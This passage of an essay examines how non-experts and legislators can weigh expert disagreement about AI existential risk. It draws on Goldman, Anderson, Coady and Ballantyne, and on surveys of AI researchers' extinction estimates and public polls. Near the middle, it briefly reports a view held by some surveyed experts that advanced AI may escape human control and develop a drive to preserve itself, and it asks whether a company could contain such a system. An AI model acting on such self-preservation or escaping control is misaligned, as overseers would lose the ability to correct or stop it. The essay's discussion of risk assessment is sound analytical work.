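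A layperson also can't weigh counterarguments she has never heard, however carefully she reads. Goldman notes that a novice is unaware of most of the "defeaters" of an expert's argument (the considerations that would undermine it) and of the replies that would undermine those defeaters. AI Impacts printed a few counterarguments under each of its ten arguments. One commenter called them consistently bad, as if the project had not been talking to good critics, and suggested others, including that today's models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing. Another commenter, who was worried about AI, thought none of the ten arguments explained very well why people should worry. Katja Grace, who worked on the list, had earlier published her own objections in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which she described as arguments that had occurred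 to her, not an exhaustive review. A layperson who read only one of these lists could easily have taken it for the whole debate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event, including how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

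| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew only a little also gained the most confidence in their estimates. The others may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account. But if the arguments had a lasting effect, the people who knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and there was no significant difference. Perhaps they had also heard replies that the newcomers had not. The evidence is weak because the audience had chosen to attend, only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

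### How the public rates arguments about AI risk

In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans across four polls. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the first poll included counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. So whether an argument for AI risk made people more or less worried seems to have depended on whether it came with counterarguments.

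The pollsters also included a control argument. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. Perhaps they agreed with the claim about music without asking whether it was relevant to a threat to humanity. Direct justification requires a reader to ask that, as well as whether the premises are true. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not analyse it carefully, so the rankings may not be reliable.

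The arguments that move the public may not be the ones that best support their conclusions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners can use such results to choose a message, but legislators can't learn from them which risk is greatest.

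### The easiness effect

A layperson may also overestimate her ability to judge an argument because someone has explained it clearly. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a 2017 experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave 73 Germans real articles about medical claims, some from the popular press and some from publications for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication* criticised the study for its small sample.

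*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) tested whether the effect persists when people already have an opinion. In the study, 43 students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change each read four short texts. Two texts gave a human cause and two gave a natural one. In each pair, one text used familiar words where the other used technical terms. The students then answered on scales from 1 to 7.

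| Average answer | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in judging from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

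Easy wording made a clear difference only when the text agreed with what the students already believed. None of these experiments tested AI risk, but if the same is true there, an easy-to-read article would make readers overconfident when it confirmed their existing view, whether they feared an AI takeover or thought the danger was hype. They would then feel little need to ask an expert.

Telling people about the easiness effect may not reduce it. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies. Students who saw plain-language versions found the research more credible than those who saw technical ones (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11), but they were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. Some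 students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect, but it made no significant difference to their answers.

Technical language can impress people too. Salzmann and colleagues cite experiments in which readers found texts more credible when they included references and details of methods. Since both plain and technical language can persuade, a council member can't correct for their effects just by distrusting one kind of speaker. She is probably safer deciding before a hearing which questions to put to an outside specialist, and asking them even if she feels she understood the testimony well.

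### Inferring who knows more

A layperson can use indirect justification without judging the premises. Goldman describes a debate in which one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while her opponent never rebuts hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. A listener who can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct may still reasonably take the pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out. The losing expert might have had less time to speak, or might have been defending a true claim that takes longer to explain than to attack.

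Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a simpler test, which is to check whether someone keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. She calls this dialogic irrationality. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that there are no fossils showing a transition from one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats the claim, and a layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist.

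The dispute over distraction appears to include a similar case. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2023 a *Nature* editorial and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru both argued that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harms AI already causes. The same year, a writer called Grunewald replied with evidence that policymakers were not ignoring current harms, that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. In April 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

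But this does not show that Mitchell was being irrational. She was not one of the people Grunewald had answered, and there is no sign that she had read the reply. Anderson says the test applies only when we can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other. Grunewald's evidence was also less decisive than the palaeontologist's. One series of transitional fossils is enough to refute the claim that there are none, but figures on searches and funding only make it less likely that existential risk is crowding out other concerns.

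A journalist could make the test fairer by putting Grunewald's evidence to Mitchell and seeing whether she addressed it. The journalist could also put Thorstad's objection to someone who warns of an AI takeover. If that person replied only that power is useful for almost any goal, they would be repeating the claim that Thorstad had already distinguished from the one the argument needs. Legislators could do the same at hearings by asking follow-up questions, though in Congress they often have little time for them.

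Coaching makes both Goldman's and Anderson's tests less reliable. Goldman suggests that quick, smooth answers may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, but he calls this evidence tenuous, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. AI companies can afford to prepare their witnesses, and so can some of the groups that campaign against them. A written exchange removes the effect of a confident voice, but careful preparation can still sway the reader.

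A prepared speaker can also pass Anderson's test with a bad answer. In her example, the denier might have said that two of the fossil whales were reptiles. That would be false, but it would have the form of a reply, and a layperson who didn't know the whales were mammals couldn't fault it. Letting the exchange continue can reduce the problem, because the palaeontologist can then explain how we know they were mammals, and the denier has to answer that too.

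## Counting experts who agree

If a council member cannot choose between two witnesses from their arguments, she can ask what other experts think. If most AI researchers side with one witness, she might reasonably trust that witness more, but how much more should depend on how those researchers came to agree.

Goldman gives two examples of agreement that proves little. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Someone who hears a rumour from four neighbours who are all just passing it on has little more reason to believe it than if she had heard it from one.

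### When another expert's agreement is evidence

Learning that somebody believes a claim is evidence for it only if that person would have been less likely to believe it had it been false. Suppose X and Y are putative experts, and H is the claim that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems within ten years. A council member who learns that X believes H should multiply her odds on H by the likelihood ratio, where the vertical bar means "given that":

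P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If she also learns that Y believes H, she needs the ratio for the pair:

P(X and Y believe H | H is true) / P(X and Y believe H | H is false)

The probability that both believe H is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. So the ratio for the pair is X's ratio multiplied by this fraction:

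P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)

Everything that Y adds is in that fraction. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and her odds stay where they were. Y doesn't have to be a perfect copy for this to happen. If Y goes along with X 40% of the time whether or not H is true, the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

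P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)

In other words, given that X believes the claim, Y must be likelier to agree when it is true than when it is false.

In an invented example, the council member starts by giving H a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 4. Learning that X believes H therefore raises her odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Whether they change again depends on Y.

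| The other expert, Y | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Fraction | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 31% |
| Follows X 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 31% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 64% |

In the last row, X and Y are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, X's opinion doesn't change the probability of Y's.

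A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten experts believe H but nine of them blindly follow the tenth, while two independent experts, each as reliable as X, reject it. The ten together multiply her odds by 4, and each of the two divides them by 4, leaving odds of 1 to 36, a probability of less than 3%. For this reason Goldman would not trust creation scientists over evolutionary biologists even if the creation scientists outnumbered the biologists, since he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

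A layperson can sometimes find out how one expert, Y, came to share the opinion of another, X. Y may have reached it without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found answers to them. Goldman thinks that laypeople can often presume some independence among scientists, who tend to criticise one another. But people in the same field have commonly learned from the same few experts, so he rejects John Pollock's suggestion that we should treat experts as independent unless we know otherwise.

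Experts can also make up their own minds and still share a mistake. Ten engineers who trained in the same laboratory might each think hard about AI risk and all overlook the same thing. The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes between two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. He argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring in more varied criticism.

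### Coady's objection

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he rejects what he calls the non-independence principle, that an opinion adds nothing just because it depends on someone else's. He thinks Goldman's formal argument needs an assumption Goldman is not entitled to make, and he finds the examples of the guru and the rumour unconvincing.

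The principle looks weakest where followers choose their leaders. Suppose Y is a good judge of researchers, spent a year comparing several of them, and now believes whatever X says about AI. Y's opinion on H comes entirely from X, but Y would probably have picked someone else if X had been unreliable. A council member who learns this has reason to trust X more. If she therefore raises X's ratio from 4 to 6, her probability for H goes from 31% to 40%, as it could if Y had been partly independent.

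So the objection refutes the claim that followers never count, but it doesn't refute Goldman's inequality. A follower who is good at choosing leaders is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, as the inequality requires. By giving a blind follower a probability of 1 in both cases, Goldman assumes that the follower would have followed X either way. That is true of many followers, including those who chose X for X's charm or because their friends did.

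Coady also uses the economists' idea of an information cascade to show what is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people announce their views in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. If the first two agree, a third person whose own evidence points weakly the other way may reasonably decide that two opinions outweigh it and join them. The fourth person is in the same position, and so are those who follow. A hundred people can then agree on the strength of what two of them knew, without anyone being slavish or stupid. Coady ends with a qualified defence of relying on how many experts agree.

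A career change over AI risk is the same kind of evidence that choosing a leader can provide, though people usually have other reasons for the change too. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. His move is therefore weaker evidence of his worry than if he had given up work he expected to continue.

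### What surveys of AI researchers have found

A survey has an advantage over a list of prominent supporters because it includes people who would never have volunteered an opinion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Respondents could favour this policy because they worry about extinction, unemployment or fake videos, so the result does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

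The largest survey with published details suggests that few AI researchers worry most about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, fewer than malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll.

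AI Impacts had asked a different question in its 2023 survey, the third in a series that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Their median probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. On one version, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

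| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Share of those invited | About 15% | About 4% |
| Question | How likely is extinction or something similar? | What one thing worries you most? |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10% | 3% named existential risk |

These results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry most about criminals using AI, which is already happening. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary of the later survey, says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. In the paper, that group is 4%. The later survey did not ask researchers how likely they think extinction is, so campaigners can't use the 3% to show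 that researchers think it unlikely.

Most researchers in both surveys did not reply. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts wrote individually to everyone it could reach, did not mention risk in the invitation, and offered $50. Some people still refused because of the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

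Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Worried enthusiasts therefore cannot have produced the result by answering in large numbers. This answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the figure weaker evidence about AI. Someone who has hardly considered the question might say 5% whether the true risk was large or tiny, so by Goldman's test that person's agreement would add no evidence.

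Grace herself calls the answers guesses and does not think they are very reliable. She argues that they matter because they refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and she is probably right that they refute it. Both sets of answers are also old, since O'Donovan and colleagues collected theirs in the summer of 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon".

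### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

If the experts who worry know something the others don't, their opinions should count for more. Field (2025) looked for this difference in knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and Field notes that well-known researchers put it anywhere from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

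Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an agent that may escape control and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

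The people who saw AI as a tool knew less about the AI safety literature. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of the whole sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract reports this as the share who "had heard of" it, which understates the experts' knowledge.

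Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Each participant also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and it made little difference to their opinions. If they had merely been uninformed, one would expect a larger change, although a single passage covers very little of the research. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they are worried because they lack that knowledge.

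The sample has problems too. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study.

If experts disagree about AI because some see it as a tool and others as an agent, then fifty who see it the same way may be repeating one judgement rather than making fifty independent ones. A council member would learn more from asking why a witness sees AI as a tool or an agent than from hearing how many colleagues agree.

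It also helps a non-technical reader to look at all of a survey's answers, because a headline can report one of them accurately and still give a partial picture. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

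### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different groups of experts slightly different versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction caused by any future advance in AI, and 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The groups were separate, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the experts collectively cannot have had a precise probability in mind.

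In a report on its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it tested another way of asking members of the public about human extinction. It showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the chance of about 1 in 300,000 of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. According to AI Impacts, their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a drop that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 15 million.

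Asking for a percentage may encourage people to pick a whole number, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely says 1% or 5%. But a person who has just read about lightning may think they are expected to give a very small number. The test shows that the answers are unstable, but not which is better.

Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. She argues that researchers who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would have put 0% or 1%, but many gave 10% or more. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, though she would expect them to have come across small probabilities and lowered their estimates. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the finding. These are fair points about AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but they apply less well to polls of the public. A legislator would be rash to base a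 decision on such a poll, because almost any precaution that breaks even at 1% is worth its cost at 5% and a waste of money at one in 15 million.

Smaller differences in wording can also affect polls about policy. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. All five found a majority, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most American adults hold one of these views.

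Who answers a survey question can matter as much as its wording. Before Nate Soares spoke at Harvard, his audience answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers. Kestin and Soares report that the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. They attribute the difference from the researchers' answers partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to AI progress since 2023 and small changes in the question.

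### What a signature shows

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so a researcher who thought the chance was 1% could sign it alongside one who thought it was 50%. A signature shows that a person takes the danger seriously enough to say so in public, but not that the signatories agree on how likely it is or what to do about it.

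In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely could still refuse to sign, for example because they think a ban would be impossible to enforce. The July 2026 letter by AI company employees, on which Fortune (2026) reported, was about developing the means to slow AI down. Because the three statements address different questions, a journalist can't add up their signatures to count the experts who agree on any one of them.

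The lists also don't show what share of the researchers who saw a statement signed it, because nobody knows how many decided against signing. A survey at least gives the number invited.

Signers influence one another, and the Center for AI Safety intended some of this influence. It said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its statement was meant to overcome this. The list of names doesn't show why each person signed. Those who already held the view but had kept quiet may well have formed it independently, but the names of any who signed because Geoffrey Hinton had add little to his.

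Something similar happened in September 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) rose after the warning. Within days, Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

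Researchers at rival companies who name the same figure may not have reached it independently, since they work on the same problem and probably read much of the same research. A reader can check whether each of them had published an estimate before the others spoke. If so, they were only repeating their views when they all made statements in the same week of September, and the earlier estimates are better evidence.

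Shendruk argues that such figures have the authority of science without any data behind them. She is right that nobody has measured p(doom) the way we measure a death rate. But her article also contains a mistake that any reader could catch. She restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the claim considerably more extreme.

### Waiting for a consensus

Elizabeth Anderson advises laypeople to accept what trustworthy experts agree on and, where they disagree, to suspend judgement until there is a consensus. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disputes between experts, which seems to support Anderson's advice. A citizen who follows that advice can accept the expert consensus on climate change, but she has to suspend judgement on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because researchers' estimates run from almost nothing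 to near certainty.

That may be sound advice about what to believe, but a legislator who delays a vote leaves existing law in force, and most of that law lets companies keep building more powerful systems until someone shows that they are dangerous. The signers of the 2025 statement wanted such development prohibited until it is shown to be safe.

Whether she should wait depends on how much of the danger would come while she waits. The invented scheme from earlier costs $5 billion and would prevent $2.5 billion of expected losses if one expert is right, or $15 billion if the other is. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, adopting the scheme now has an average benefit of $8.75 billion, a net gain of $3.75 billion.

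If she waits for a consensus that shows who was right, she can save her money in the first case and adopt the scheme late in the second. If a tenth of the danger comes during the wait, adopting late would prevent $13.5 billion of losses, a net gain of $8.5 billion. The two cases are equally likely and she gains nothing in the first, so waiting is worth $4.25 billion on average, slightly more than acting now. But if 30% of the danger comes during the wait, waiting is worth only $2.75 billion. In this example, she should wait only if less than a sixth of the danger would come before the consensus does.

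If she thinks that suspending judgement means refusing to give odds on the two experts at all, she can still compare her possible mistakes. If she adopts the scheme and the danger turns out to be small, she has wasted $2.5 billion. If she rejects it and the danger turns out to be large, she has given up $10 billion. This comparison favours adopting the scheme, though it could favour rejecting a more expensive one.

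Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute while still undecided about the danger. He is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This assumes that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, which is as uncertain as the danger itself. But more research costs little and rules out no other options, so he could support it without first deciding who was right. A halt to AI development lacks those advantages, so a legislator could not vote for one on the same grounds.

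All of this assumes that experts will reach a consensus. They can work towards one deliberately, as they do in the International AI Safety Report, but it may take longer than a legislator has. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but individual estimates still differed widely in 2023, so anyone who had been waiting since 2016 for researchers to agree would still have been waiting seven years later.

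## Credentials and conflicts of interest

While researchers disagree about AI risk, a council member may still be able to rank them by their qualifications. Anderson offers a ladder of expertise for this purpose, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a science degree, or a professional qualification in an applied science far from the subject.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field.
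4. Scientists with a doctorate in another field whose skills bear on this one, such as a statistician who checks how researchers have used statistics.
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
7. Scientists whose current work other experts in the field recognise and build on.
8. Leaders of the field, whose theories or methods have become standard and who have often won its main prizes.

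Anderson thinks a layperson should give more weight to each level of expertise than to the one below it, with the largest increases at the top three levels. In a highly technical subject, she counts people at the second- and third-lowest levels as having little expertise.

Highly ranked experts can still mislead people, so Anderson adds some warning signs. An expert may be dishonest if she has a conflict of interest, has faked data or plagiarised, picks only the figures that suit her, or keeps misrepresenting her opponents. She may be evading criticism if she refuses without good reason to share her data, takes her ideas to the press before presenting them to other experts, or promotes theories that the public knows to be baseless. Another warning sign is what Anderson calls "dialogic irrationality", which is repeating a claim that others have refuted.

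Anderson tests her criteria on climate change. She imagines someone with a high-school education who looks only at the first few results of a Google search and the prominent links from them. When she tried the search, the first lasting result was Wikipedia's article on global warming, which led to a survey of scientific papers. Three-quarters of the papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, and none rejected it. Another survey found that 97% of actively publishing climatologists thought human activity contributed significantly to warming.

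Wikipedia also helped readers judge the other side's experts. A petition against the theory claimed 31,072 signers, but only about 1,400 of them said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of that group, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

Many Americans nevertheless reached the wrong answer. By 2010 only half of them believed most scientists thought the world was warming, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson blames misleading news reports, people's tendency to mix with those who agree with them, and "cultural cognition", or judging experts by whether their conclusions suit one's values. In an experiment she cites, people read about an author with strong academic credentials. When the author said climate change was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communal values called the author a trustworthy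 expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. A council member could protect herself from this bias by ranking the witnesses' credentials before she learns their views.

### Whose field is AI risk?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so both rank among the top experts in machine learning. Hinton warns that humans may lose control of AI, while LeCun puts the chance of a catastrophe at effectively zero. Anderson's reader could follow the top experts on climate science because agreement increased with expertise, but this disagreement means a reader can't do the same for AI risk.

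It is also unclear which field the ladder should measure. Whether humanity will lose control of AI depends partly on how training shapes a system's aims (machine learning), whether a company could contain a system that tried to escape (computer security), when such systems will exist (forecasting), how much work businesses will hand over to them (economics) and whether rival governments would agree to slow down (international politics). A leader in one of these fields is usually on the third or fourth rung in the others, and nobody is near the top in all five.

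Anderson's ladder also relies on doctorates and published papers, but much AI research happens inside companies that do not publish it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that part of his job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. That experience is relevant to his testimony but has no place on the ladder. Anderson's warning sign about going to the press first also helps little, because people on every side of the AI dispute do it.

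### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) calls experts trespassers when they pass confident judgement outside their own field. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work. Pauling accused them of fraud, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. *Pseudoexpertise* distinguishes trespassers from fake experts on the grounds that a trespasser need not claim to be an expert in the second field. Even without such a claim, audiences may assume that a Nobel laureate knows what he is talking about.

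Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The probability of an AI takeover is also a hybridized question, so by his standard almost everyone who states it with confidence is trespassing, whether they are alarmed or dismissive.

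Ballantyne does not object to experts investigating such questions. But he thinks that an expert who knows she lacks another field's evidence or skills should become less confident, unless she has one of three defences:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on this ground, and a sceptic might say the same of research on AI safety. But outsiders often dismiss a field because they know too little about it.
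- Her own field's evidence settles the question. She then has to explain why other well-informed people are still arguing about it.
- Her skills work in the other field too. In an experiment from 1908, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. So knowledge can transfer to a new task, but Ballantyne argues that this often fails and that people mistakenly believe it has succeeded. Even someone with the right skills still needs the other field's evidence.

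An expert can avoid making claims outside her field by making her conclusions conditional. An economist may say that wages will fall if AI systems can do most office work by 2030, without saying whether the systems will be able to do it. Legislators could ask every witness which of her assumptions fall outside her field, and then ask specialists in the relevant fields about those assumptions.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with trespassing. In Ballantyne's view, trespassers lack evidence or skills, so their judgements are unreliable. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they think trespassers almost always lack a sense of how and to whom to defer, which comes from long experience in a field. For example, a physicist might understand every AI safety paper she reads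 without knowing which results specialists have stopped trusting.

Noah Smith raises a different objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Philosophers of religion treat the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser, but Smith asks why religion should belong to them and not to clergy or sociologists. Similarly, machine-learning researchers can accuse philosophers of trespassing on AI, and people who have studied existential risk for decades can accuse machine-learning researchers of trespassing on their field. A layperson learns little from such an accusation unless someone names the evidence that the accused person has missed.

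Courts may find trespassing easier to spot than legislatures do, because a court normally decides what subject a witness is there to speak about, while a legislative hearing on AI may cover anything from software to China. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often recognise trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record, and that it isn't enough for an expert witness to say she is not speaking as an expert on some point.

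### How much a critic can learn

A critic can acquire some expertise without becoming a scientist. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its specialists do. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists.

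Collins had spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test, he and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the written answers. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

A journalist who has covered AI for years could reach a similar level and notice when a witness avoids a question or presents a disputed result as settled. Reading alone is unlikely to be enough, because specialists seldom say in papers what they think of one another's work. The critic also risks adopting the views of the people she talks to. Someone who has spent five years among safety researchers may use their terms fluently but know little about why other machine-learning researchers disagree with them. Few legislators have time to learn this way, but they can hire staff who already have.

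### What an interest does to testimony

If a layperson has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, Goldman thinks the layperson should trust the second expert more. An expert can be biased without lying. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a reputation with them to protect, and this may affect what she sincerely believes.

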